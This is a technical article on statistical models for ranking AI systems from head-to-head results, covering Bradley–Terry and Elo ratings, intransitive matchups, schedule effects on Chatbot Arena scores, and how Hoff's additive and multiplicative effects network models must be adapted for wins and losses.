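# Latent Factor Models of Head-to-Head Results: Separating Skill from Matchup Effects in Comparisons of AI Systems

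## What do head-to-head results record, and what does a Bradley–Terry ranking assume?

A head-to-head result records which of two AI systems did better in a direct comparison. The comparison may be a game of Go between two programs or a person's vote between two chatbots' answers to the same question. Organisations that rank systems from such results often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one number, its rating, and predicts every matchup from the difference between the two ratings. One number per system is enough when strength carries over from one opponent to the next, but it cannot describe a pattern like rock-paper-scissors. Latent factor models keep the rating and add a few more numbers per system to describe how well it does against particular kinds of opponent. These numbers are called latent because statisticians infer them from the results and never observe them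 directly.

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) led the overall ranking on Arena, a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. It had 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon (High) had 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Seven points is too little to separate the two, but Carbon also stood 39 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Max), which ranked 22nd. That larger gap could reflect a difference in skill, or Carbon may have met a set of opponents that happened to suit it. Latent factor models try to separate these two effects.

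### Where the results come from

Games between programs give the cleanest data, because the rules decide who won. For example, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses results among eight Go programs, seven of them variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

Chatbots have no scoreboard of that kind, so people judge them. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced Arena under its original name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that it is hard to set a consistent grading scale across thousands of strangers, whereas anyone can pick the better of two answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and picks the better reply, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the replies only after the vote. The public log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're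 Getting Pickier* holds 1.8 million of these votes up to August 2024, and by February 2026 Arena had counted more than five million. The platform chooses the pairs, and its sampling weights change as models come and go. Some pairs therefore meet far more often than others, and this uneven schedule can distort ratings.

A language model can also judge the answers. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions on which a model such as GPT-4 grades the answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a cheap approximation to human preference.

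All of these records are relative, so a vote for the left-hand answer doesn't show whether either answer was good. This is a limitation, but relative records can also stay stable when voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of models that never changed and found that, between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because voters became harder to please. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The basic Bradley–Terry model uses only wins and losses, so an analyst has to drop the undecided votes or count each as half a win.

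### From counts to win logits

Suppose there are three systems, A, B and C, and each pair meets 100 times with no ties. Each entry is the number of times the row system beat the column system.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55 | 90 |
| **B** | 45 | – | 52 |
| **C** | 10 | 48 | – |

Dividing by 100 gives win rates of 0.55 for A against B, 0.52 for B against C, and 0.90 for A against C. These rates come from an invented example in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). Win rates are awkward to add and subtract because they must stay between 0 and 1, and because equal differences in win rate can correspond to very different changes in the odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while going from 0.94 to 0.99 raises them from about 16 to 99.

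The logarithm of the odds removes both difficulties. If p_ij is the probability that system i beats system j, the win logit is

m_ij = log( p_ij / p_ji ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero for an even match, positive when i is the favourite, and free to take any size. For the three systems:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| **B** | −0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **C** | −2.20 | −0.08 | 0 |

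Each entry below the diagonal is the negative of the corresponding entry above the diagonal. Every win for A over B is a loss for B against A, so swapping the two systems inverts the odds, which changes the sign of their logarithm. A matrix with this property, m_ji = −m_ij throughout, is skew-symmetric. The property follows from how wins and losses are counted and involves no assumption about skill.

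### The Bradley–Terry formula and Elo points

The assumption about skill enters with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

m_ij = r_i − r_j,

where r_i is the rating of system i. In terms of probability, p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function that turns a logit back into a probability. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount.

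The Elo system used in chess is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. It gives i a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)), using powers of ten instead of powers of e and dividing the rating difference by 400. One logit is 400/log(10), or about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon gives it about a 51 per cent chance.

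In either version, predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 1527 has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of doing this as making the ratings sum to zero or setting one system's rating to zero.

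To fit the ratings, statisticians look for the values that make the observed results most probable. Say that i beat j in y_ij of their n_ij comparisons, and treat the comparisons as independent, with a fixed win probability for each pair. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability of the whole table (the log-likelihood) is then the sum, over all pairs with i < j, of

y_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (n_ij − y_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i).

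Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, use the same sum but replace the rating difference with an unrestricted win logit m_ij. This removes the restriction on m_ij without changing how wins are counted. Arena used to publish Elo scores, which in their original form move up or down after each game. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with fitted Bradley–Terry coefficients because these are better statistical estimates, and Arena's *FAQ* still lists Bradley–Terry as the method.

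A table for 100 systems has 4,950 separate win probabilities, and Bradley–Terry describes all of them with 99 free parameters. This severe restriction is much of the model's appeal, because it allows predictions for two systems that have never met, provided that chains of other opponents connect them. A model with no restriction could not predict that match.

### Systems that have played few games

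If a newcomer has won all four of its games, this kind of fitting gives it an infinite rating, because raising its rating always makes four straight wins more probable. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the best-fitting ratings are all finite exactly when, however the systems are divided into two groups, each group contains a system that has beaten a member of the other. A finite rating can still rest on very few games. A newcomer with three wins in four games against average opponents is rated 191 Elo points above average, the same as a system with 300 wins in 400.

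The standard remedy is to use random effects, which treat the ratings as draws from a common distribution, typically a bell curve centred on the average system. The estimated ratings then depend on both this distribution and the results. If the curve has a standard deviation of half a logit, or 87 Elo points, the most probable rating for the system with 300 wins in 400 games drops only from 191 points to 181, because 400 games provide much more information than the curve does. The same curve lowers the newcomer with three wins in four from 191 to 35, and the unbeaten newcomer from infinity to 70.

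So a random effect pulls every system's rating towards the average, and the pull is strongest for systems with the least evidence. Analysts usually estimate the width of the assumed distribution of ratings from the data as well. An exceptional new system will therefore look ordinary until it has more results. Arena has a simpler safeguard. According to IT之家, a new model enters its ranking only after collecting enough votes. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) uses a related method to pull the part of the results that ratings cannot explain towards zero, unless the data strongly support a different value.

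### Additive results and transitive results

Bradley–Terry requires results to be additive, meaning that every win logit is the difference between two ratings. Any two win rates among three systems then determine the third, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) starts from this consequence. The results for systems A, B and C are far from additive. The logits 0.20 (A over B) and 0.08 (B over C) add up to 0.28, so A should beat C about 57 times in 100, but it won 90 times.

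The curl measures the size of such a failure. For three systems it is the sum of the win logits around the triangle, m_ij + m_jk + m_ki, which here is 0.20 + 0.08 − 2.20 = −1.92. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.44, so chance is a poor explanation. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) brought the curl into ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, where they compare it to currency exchange. If changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars leaves a profit, no single list of currency values can explain all the exchange rates. They also show that if every pair has met, the results are additive exactly when the curl is zero for every triple. If some pairs have never met, a longer loop can be inconsistent even when every complete triangle has zero curl.

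Transitivity is a weaker condition. Results are transitive if, whenever i usually beats j and j usually beats k, i usually beats k. They are not transitive if they contain a cycle, in which each system usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Three sets of win rates show how these conditions differ.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Curl | Additive? | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
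| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.00 | yes | no |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.90 | −1.92 | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.22 | no | yes |

A cycle of three always produces a curl, because all the logits around it have the same sign and cannot cancel. A curl can also occur without a cycle, and its size is a poor guide to whether there is one, since the table with no cycle has the larger curl. This distinction is the main point of *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), which says that additive games are always transitive but many transitive games are not additive.

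Observed results can also form a cycle by chance. If three identical systems play one game per pair, this happens a quarter of the time. A true cycle is a pattern in the win probabilities, so establishing one takes repeated comparisons.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever i has at least an even chance against j and j has at least an even chance against k, i has at least an even chance against k. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if, under the same conditions, i's chance against k is at least as high as the larger of the other two chances. Bradley–Terry implies the strong form, but the converse is false. For example, A, B and C satisfy the strong form because 0.90 is larger than both 0.55 and 0.52, but their log-odds are far from additive.

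*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses car buying to illustrate how such a table might arise. A buyer always chooses the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise usually chooses the more comfortable one. Suppose four cars run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, with comfort in the same order. Everyone agrees on the ranking, and there is no cycle. But the first car beats the third only seven times in eight, on comfort, while the second beats the fourth every time, on fuel. No single scale of quality fits all the choices, because the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair.

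Which of the two assumptions fails depends on the subject. Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choice that rejected models based on rating differences but were usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. In Lee and Chen's best-predicting model of professional matches in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, more than 70 per cent of player triples violated their version of stochastic transitivity, which is close to the strong form.

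A ranking can mislead even when the results contain no cycle. Fitted to the 300 comparisons among A, B and C, Bradley–Terry puts A 122 Elo points above B, which predicts that A wins 67 per cent of their meetings. A actually won 55 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points. The other 87 points come from the results against C, chiefly A's lopsided record. That record may reflect general skill that doesn't show in A's close matches with B, or a weakness in C that A happens to exploit, and the rating gap is the same either way. Removing C from the pool shrinks A's lead over B to 35 points, though neither system has changed.

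## What does a Bradley–Terry ranking report when matchups are not additive?

A's lead over B depends on C because a Bradley–Terry fit uses how many games each system won and whom it played, but not which of those games it won. If results are additive, the win totals contain all the information about the ratings. Otherwise, each rating is a kind of average over opponents that changes with the schedule.

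### Predicted wins equal actual wins

At the best fit, no small change to a rating can raise the log-likelihood, so its slope with respect to every r_i is zero. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Each win of i over j therefore adds 1 − σ(r_i − r_j) to the slope for r_i, and each loss subtracts σ(r_i − r_j). Summing over all of i's games and setting the result to zero gives

Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = w_i,

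where w_i is the number of games that i won. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i on the schedule it actually played. Hamilton and colleagues call this equation the retrodictive criterion, because it concerns results that are already in.

The equation contains the schedule and the win totals but no individual result y_ij. Any two tables with the same schedule and win totals therefore produce the same ratings. In the running example, A won 145 of its 200 games, B won 97 and C won 58. With 100 games per pair, 56 different tables have those totals. Here are three of them, with the Bradley–Terry predictions.

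| | A's wins over B | B's wins over C | A's wins over C | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 55 | 52 | 90 | no |
| Second table | 45 | 42 | 100 | yes: B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Third table | 100 | 97 | 45 | yes: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Bradley–Terry prediction | 66.9 | 63.9 | 78.1 | no |

The second and third tables contain cycles that run in opposite directions, yet the fit puts A 122 Elo points above B in both. Giving A one more win over B, B one more over C, and C one more over A turns one table into the other. Each system gains one win and loses one, so its total does not change. Balduzzi and colleagues compare this to the way different joint probability distributions can have the same marginals.

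Hamilton and colleagues also argue the converse, that judging strength by win totals alone implicitly assumes additivity. If the totals contain all the information about strength in the results, then reversing three results that form a cycle, which doesn't change the totals, can't change the probability of the whole table either. This requires the curl to be zero for every triple, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

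Many sets of win probabilities would reproduce the same win totals. Bradley–Terry selects the set with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcomes are. Roughly speaking, the model keeps every match as close to even as the totals allow. This is a reasonable default for an analyst who knows only the totals, but the full table also shows the results between each pair of systems.

When every pair meets equally often, the fitting condition also settles the order of the ranking. Let each pair play m games, and credit every system with m imaginary games against itself, half of them won. The condition becomes

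m Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = w_i + m/2,

with the sum now running over all the systems, including i. The left side is the same increasing function of r_i for everyone, so a system with more wins always has a higher rating. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove this result and extend it to schedules in which the chance of a pairing is the product of two separate chances, one for each player. On a balanced schedule, then, a Bradley–Terry ranking lists the systems in order of total wins. The model determines the gaps between them.

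### A pure cycle on different schedules

Matchups can be lopsided even when all systems have the same average skill. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each 75 per cent of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, every system wins 75 against one opponent and 25 against the other, for 100 wins in total. All three ratings are therefore equal, and the model predicts an even match for every pair. The ranking is fair because the systems have equal average skill, but each prediction is off by 25 percentage points.

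Suppose instead that A and B play 800 games while the other two pairs still play 100 each. A now wins 600 games against B and 25 against C, or 625 out of 900. B wins 275 out of 900, and C wins 100 out of 200. Since C has won exactly half its games and the table is symmetrical around it, its rating lies midway between the other two. If x is A's lead over B, the fitting condition for A is

800 σ(x) + 100 σ(x/2) = 625,

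which gives x ≈ 0.87 logits, or 152 Elo points. The model now predicts that A will beat C in 61 per cent of their games. A actually wins 25 per cent of them.

Moving the 800 games to another pair changes the leader. The ratings below are in Elo points and sum to zero.

| Games A–B | Games B–C | Games C–A | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
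| 800 | 100 | 100 | +76 | −76 | 0 |
| 100 | 800 | 100 | 0 | +76 | −76 |
| 100 | 100 | 800 | −76 | 0 | +76 |

Any of the three systems can rank first without any change in the win probabilities. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* makes the same point with players who each always make the same choice of rock, paper or scissors. If rock meets scissors most often, rock ranks first.

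More data would not help, because 152 points is the correct best-fitting rating gap for the second schedule. With 1,000 games on that schedule, the 95 per cent interval for A's lead over B is about 25 points either side of 152, and with 10,000 games in the same proportions it shrinks to about 8 points either side. The interval measures how precisely the data determine the best-fitting gap for that particular schedule.

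The problem in the example comes from combining an uneven schedule with a curl. When results are additive, the fitted ratings converge to the true ones under a very general class of schedules fixed in advance, including uneven ones, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. The schedule still affects how much data the fit needs.

### Where Elo ratings settle

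The results so far concern ratings fitted to a whole table at once. The original Elo method updates them game by game. If s is 1 when i wins and 0 when it loses, then after a game against j

r_i increases by η (s − σ(r_i − r_j)),

and r_j falls by the same amount, where η is a fixed step size. An upset moves many points and an expected win moves few. With a cycle in the pool, one might expect the ratings to chase each other for ever.

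They do have a resting point, according to Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. Their analysis holds the win probabilities p_ij fixed, along with the probability q_ij that the next game is between i and j. The expected change in every rating is then zero when

Σ_j q_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j q_ij p_ij for every i.

This is the fitting condition again, with long-run frequencies in place of counts. They prove that exactly one set of ratings satisfies it, up to the choice of zero point, if chains of opponents connect all the systems. They also prove that if the win logits are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. So Elo ratings have definite long-run values under intransitivity, but those values depend on the schedule as well as the systems.

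A short proof shows how much the schedule can change the ratings. If a schedule leaves only one chain of opponents between any two systems, ratings can match every observed win probability exactly, and the gap between two systems is the sum of the win logits along the chain. In the 75 per cent cycle, each of those logits is log 3, or about 1.10. If only A–B and B–C games take place, A ends up 2.20 logits (382 Elo points) above C and is predicted to beat C 90 per cent of the time. If only B–C and C–A games take place, C ends up 191 points above A. Additive results would give the same sum along every chain between two systems, but when the curl is non-zero, two chains can give different sums.

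This result has two practical limits. First, the resting point describes average movement, but every game shifts real Elo ratings, so they keep jumping around it. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan could not show that the jumps settle into a stable distribution. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that even when true ratings exist, scores updated game by game do not converge to them, whereas a fit to the whole table does. Second, the analysis assumes a fixed schedule, but many platforms choose pairings based on current ratings. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Tang and colleagues examined, the ratings of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models tended to be paired with other strong models.

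### Misranking without a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of head-to-head games among three players with a clear order: player 1 usually beats both of the others, and player 2 usually beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55 per cent of its games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95 per cent of its games against player 3.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
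| **Player 1** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| **Player 2** | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| **Player 3** | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

Player 2 has the larger total and therefore the higher rating, by about 77 Elo points. The model predicts that player 2 will win 61 per cent of its games against player 1, but player 2 wins only 45 per cent. The schedule does not cause this error, because every pair meets equally often here.

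The fitting condition determines when this reversal occurs within the family. If player 1 beats both opponents with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, their totals are 2γ and 1 − γ + δ. Player 2 therefore ranks above player 1 whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. With γ at 0.55, this happens if player 2 beats player 3 more than 65 per cent of the time. A reversal is possible for any γ below two thirds.

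Whether this is an error depends on what the ranking is for. Bertrand and colleagues count it as a failure because the ratings predict the wrong winner in a match between players 1 and 2. Yet player 2 wins more games against this pool. Voting theorists have long argued over the same choice. A Condorcet winner beats every rival head to head, while the Borda count picks the candidate with the highest total score, and the two can differ. A balanced Bradley–Terry ranking gives the same order as the Borda count. For a match between players 1 and 2, their head-to-head record is the better guide, but someone choosing one of them to play the whole pool may well prefer player 2.

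Strong stochastic transitivity would rule out this reversal. It would require player 1 to do at least as well as player 2 against player 3 and every other opponent, so the better player could never have the smaller total in a balanced schedule. Tang and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry then recovers the true order, given enough balanced data. In the running example, the fit therefore puts A, B and C in the right order, even though it gets the gaps wrong.

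But that protection disappears when the schedule is uneven, as Tang and colleagues demonstrate with five players who satisfy the strong form. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60 per cent of games, and each of them beats player 5 in 99 per cent. Only four pairings take place, all equally often: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3's results against player 5 place it 4.60 logits above player 5. Player 2 never meets player 5, so its rating relative to player 5 depends on its games against player 4, whom it beats 70 per cent of the time. Because player 4 is barely better than player 5, player 2 is rated only 0.89 logits above player 5. The gap of 3.71 logits implies that player 3 would win about 98 per cent of its games against player 2, when it would actually lose 60 per cent of them.

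Confidence intervals made the order in that example look more secure than it was. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on the schedule and resampled them as Chatbot Arena had done. The interval for player 2 ran from 0.72 to 1.17 logits and the one for player 3 from 4.18 to 4.68, so they did not overlap.

### The case for a single rating

One defence of Bradley–Terry is that its ratings can be a sound summary of average results even if the model is wrong about individual matchups, as long as one states which average they summarise. For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues define an AI system's score as its rating in the Bradley–Terry fit that best predicts votes when every pair is equally likely to meet. This score is well defined whether or not the results are additive.

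To estimate the ratings that best fit a uniform schedule from an uneven one, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability of sampling that pair. In the cycle with 800 A–B games, the sampling probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each A–B game gets a weight of 1.25 and every other game a weight of 10, so each pair counts as 1,000 games and the three ratings become equal again. Chiang and colleagues also use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the model is wrong. The resulting intervals are for the ratings that best fit a uniform schedule, not for any particular head-to-head win rate.

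Arena still needs this correction because its policy allows it to sample new and leading models more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the sampling probabilities are set. That is right for the uniform-schedule score if there are enough votes and every pair has some chance of meeting, since reweighting cannot supply results for a pair that never meets. Very large weights on rare pairs also add noise. The scores still depend on the pool after reweighting, because copies of an opponent that a system beats inflate that system's rating, as Balduzzi and colleagues note.

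The other defence of Bradley–Terry is that it can predict a matchup better than the raw win rate when data are sparse. If 100 systems play 20,000 games spread evenly across pairs, each pair plays about four games. A win rate estimated from four games has a standard error of about 25 percentage points when the match is close. Bradley–Terry uses all 400 games that each system played, and its prediction for a close match has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Matchup effects add further error to that prediction, but for a typical pair this error would have to reach roughly 25 points before the raw win rate became more accurate.

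Tang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for ratings that change game by game. They split a method's total prediction loss into the loss of the model with the best parameters in hindsight and the extra loss from having to learn those parameters. A richer model can reduce the first part but has more parameters to learn. For Elo, they bound the extra loss per game by a constant times √(N/T), for N players and T games, even when the results are not additive. They rejected the Bradley–Terry assumption on all eight datasets they tested, including the Chatbot Arena votes, but found that Elo often predicted better than richer models where players had few games.

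## What is an additive and multiplicative effects model, and how must it change for wins and losses?

Statisticians who study networks also work with data on pairs, such as exports from one country to another or whether one pupil names another as a friend. They call each pair a dyad, and they have long needed to describe matchup effects without giving every dyad its own parameter. Peter Hoff, a statistician at Duke University, developed a model in which each member of a dyad has some effects that add and others that multiply. *Additive and Multiplicative Effects Network Models* (Hoff, 2021) builds this model in stages from data on international trade. Hoff did not design it for contests, and almost every part of it must change when the data are wins and losses.

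### Exporters and importers

The trade data cover 30 countries with large economies. Let y_ij be country i's exports to country j in 1990, on a logarithmic scale. The table has 870 entries because exports from i to j and from j to i are counted separately. The average entry is 0.68, according to *Dyadic data analysis with amen* (Hoff, 2015), a software tutorial that uses the same example. The entry for Argentina's exports to Brazil is 1.76, and the entry for Brazil's exports to Argentina is 1.69.

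The simplest version of the model is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + ε_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, the row effect a_i is how far country i's exports tend to exceed it, and the column effect b_j is the same for country j's imports. The error ε_ij is what remains of the flow from i to j. The United States has the largest effect in both roles, 1.48 as an exporter and 1.56 as an importer. Differences between exporters account for about 34 per cent of the variation in the table, and differences between importers for another 34 per cent.

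The rows and columns here are the same countries, whereas in most two-way tables they are different kinds of thing, such as wheat varieties and fields. A country's exporter effect may therefore resemble its importer effect, and the error for i's exports to j may resemble the error for j's exports to i. In the trade data both correlations are strong, at 0.98 for the country effects and 0.86 for the errors.

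The social relations model, which Warner, Kenny and Stoto introduced in social psychology in 1979, includes both correlations. It treats a_i and b_i as random effects with variances σ_a² and σ_b² and covariance σ_ab. The errors have variance σ_ε², and the two errors within a dyad have correlation ρ. Everything else is independent. Each entry then has variance σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ε², and two entries are correlated only if they share a country.

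| Two flows | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| i to j, i to k | the exporter | σ_a² |
| i to j, k to j | the importer | σ_b² |
| i to j, j to k | j, as importer and then exporter | σ_ab |
| i to j, j to i | both countries | 2σ_ab + ρσ_ε² |

An analysis that ignores all this has to make odd assumptions. *Inferential Approaches for Network Analysis* (Minhas, Hoff and Ward, 2016) points out that such an analysis must treat Japan's declaration of war on the United States as independent of the United States' decision to go to war with Japan.

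The model can also include measured variables. If x_ij is a list of measurements on the pair and β is a list of coefficients, then β'x_ij is their weighted sum, which replaces μ. Hoff used this term to test whether a country's polity score, a measure of citizens' access to government, predicts its trade. When all 870 flows are treated as independent, the exporter's score has a coefficient of 0.015 and a standard error of 0.004, which looks like strong evidence. The social relations model gives the same coefficient but a standard error of 0.016, which is too large to support that conclusion. There are only 30 countries, and each one's score appears 29 times in the exporter column. Anyone using a million votes on 100 chatbots to test which properties of a chatbot predict winning faces the same problem.

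### Patterns among three countries

Additive effects cannot describe patterns that involve three countries at once. In many networks, if country i trades more than expected with both j and k, then j and k also tend to trade more than expected with each other.

Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, tests for such patterns with the sum

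Σ ε_ij ε_jk ε_ki

over all triples, using the residuals from an ordinary regression as estimates of the errors. The test compares the observed sum with the sums from many artificial tables, each simulated from the fitted model. If the model is adequate, the observed value should look like a typical simulated one. For the social relations model with regressors, the simulated values did not even overlap with it.

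Every deviation in the model comes from normally distributed quantities with mean zero. The average product of any three such quantities is zero, because each positive product is as likely as its negative, so better estimates of the same effects would not have helped.

Hoff's remedy is to give each country two short lists of r latent numbers, u_i for its behaviour as an exporter and v_i for its behaviour as an importer. The full model is

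y_ij = β'x_ij + a_i + b_j + u_i'v_j + ε_ij,

where u_i'v_j multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Exports from i to j exceed the additive prediction when u_i and v_j are large and point the same way. To see how this produces a three-way pattern, take r = 1. The product of the multiplicative effects around a triple is u_i v_j · u_j v_k · u_k v_i, which regroups as (u_i v_i)(u_j v_j)(u_k v_k). If u and v are positively correlated across countries, each bracket is positive on average, and so is the whole product.

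With r = 2 the model passed the check, and its simulated sums centred roughly on the observed one. The 2021 version of the paper uses four statistics, two on triples of countries and two that multiply four flows together. The social relations model failed all four, and the full model showed no substantial misfit on any. The estimated lists also grouped countries by geography, with one cluster of Pacific Rim countries and another of mostly European ones. The regressors already included distance, but a single straight-line relationship between log distance and log trade had missed these regional groups. Hoff suggests reading the latent numbers as stand-ins for unrecorded traits.

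This kind of check is a weaker test than predicting unseen data, because the model has to reproduce a feature of the data it was fitted to, and it has four extra numbers per country to do so. On a network of collaborations over Swiss climate policy, Minhas and colleagues found that the model predicted better out of sample than two popular alternatives.

Only the products of the latent numbers have a definite meaning. Fosdick and Hoff (2013) note in *Testing and Modeling Dependencies Between a Network and Nodal Attributes* that doubling every u_i and halving every v_i leaves all the predictions unchanged.

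### Yes-or-no outcomes

Friendship surveys often record only whether pupil i names pupil j. For such data, Hoff keeps the model but treats y_ij as a hidden score. The observed outcome s_ij is 1 if y_ij is above zero and 0 otherwise. With normal errors, this is a probit model, and the probability of a 1 is Φ(β'x_ij + a_i + b_j + u_i'v_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The error variance has to be fixed, usually at 1, because doubling every hidden score would not change any outcome.

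In friendship data, each pair of pupils has two outcomes, because either pupil may name the other as a friend whether or not the other names them. A game between two AI systems has only one outcome, which a table of results shows twice, once for each system.

### What wins and losses rule out

Let s_ij = 1 mean that i beat j. Leaving ties aside, s_ji is then always 1 − s_ij, and the hidden scores satisfy y_ij = −y_ji. So y_ij equals half of y_ij − y_ji, and writing out that difference gives

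y_ij = ½β'(x_ij − x_ji) + ½[(a_i − b_i) − (a_j − b_j)] + ½(u_i'v_j − v_i'u_j) + ½(ε_ij − ε_ji).

No score has changed, but now every part separately reverses its sign when i and j swap places.

In the additive part each system has a single number, ½(a_i − b_i). If a_i now stands for that number, the additive part is a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The column effect has become minus the row effect, because whatever makes a system good at winning also makes it hard to beat. The correlation of 0.98 between the two effects in the trade data becomes exactly −1. The variance of an entry is still the sum of its parts, 2σ_a² + σ_ε². (Both the 2015 tutorial and the 2018 preprint print an extra 2σ_ab in this variance, which the 2021 paper drops. For trade the slip merely inflates the total. For wins, where σ_ab = −σ_a², it would cancel the whole contribution of skill.)

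The two errors within a dyad also have a correlation of −1, because i's error against j is the negative of j's error against i. The rest of the formula is the win logit m_ij. If the error follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the probability that i beats j is σ(m_ij), as in Bradley–Terry. Each repeated game between i and j gets a new error, but m_ij stays the same.

The multiplicative part loses more. Suppose system i has u = 1 and v = 0.5, and system j has u = 0.4 and v = 1. Then u_i v_j = 1.0 and u_j v_i = 0.2. Their average, 0.6, is the symmetric half of the term, which cancels because it is the same in both directions. Half their difference remains, which is 0.4 for i against j and −0.4 for j against i. If the two systems had equal additive effects, i would win about 60 per cent of the games.

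The cancelled half includes the kind of pattern that makes the trade example easy to interpret. Two Pacific Rim countries can both export unusually large amounts to each other, but two AI systems cannot both win unusually often against each other. Some network models capture only symmetric patterns like this. In the latent distance model, for example, ties grow stronger as two units get closer in an unobserved space. Distance is the same in both directions, so the model cannot help explain wins and losses.

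With r = 1, and with the factor of one half absorbed into the u's, the win logit is

m_ij = a_i − a_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

The last two terms together are called the planar term because (u_i, v_i) places each system at a point in a plane. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, proposed the same formula for football and credited an equivalent earlier model to Stanescu. They suggest that it may suit a sport in which at least two qualities decide the result, such as fitness and strategy. They also show that Bradley–Terry is a special case of the planar term, with every v_i equal to 1, so separating the two parts of the formula requires a further rule. Lee and Chen avoid the issue by modelling the whole table of win logits as one skew-symmetric matrix of approximately low rank, with no separate ratings.

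### Moving first and appearing first

The intercept μ is the same in y_ij and y_ji, so it cancels. It has to, because i and j are only labels, and an advantage for whichever system the analyst lists first would be meaningless. Some order effects are real, such as an advantage for the system that moves first in a game or a judge's habit of favouring the answer on the left. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses the same extra parameter for order effects like the judge's and for home advantage in sport.

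Let z be +1 when i has the favoured position and −1 when j has it. The term hz changes sign when i and j swap roles, so it can stay in the model. If i's win logit against j is 0.3 before this term is added, and h is 0.2, then i wins 62 per cent of the games in which it has the position and 52 per cent of the others. Alternating the positions lets an analyst estimate h. If one system always goes first, its estimated additive effect includes the advantage, and the system looks stronger than it is.

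A system may also handle moving first better than moving second, or the reverse. The analyst can then let rows stand for the system that moves first and columns for its opponent. The entries for "i first against j" and "j first against i" now describe different games, so the table need not be skew-symmetric and separate row and column effects make sense again.

### Why standard software counts each game twice

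RDocumentation's *ame* lists the default settings of an R function that fits Hoff's models. By default, the function assumes a directed network, estimates separate row and column effects and a within-dyad correlation, and includes no multiplicative term. A full win table records A's win over B as a 1 for A over B and a 0 for B over A, and the function treats these as two observations.

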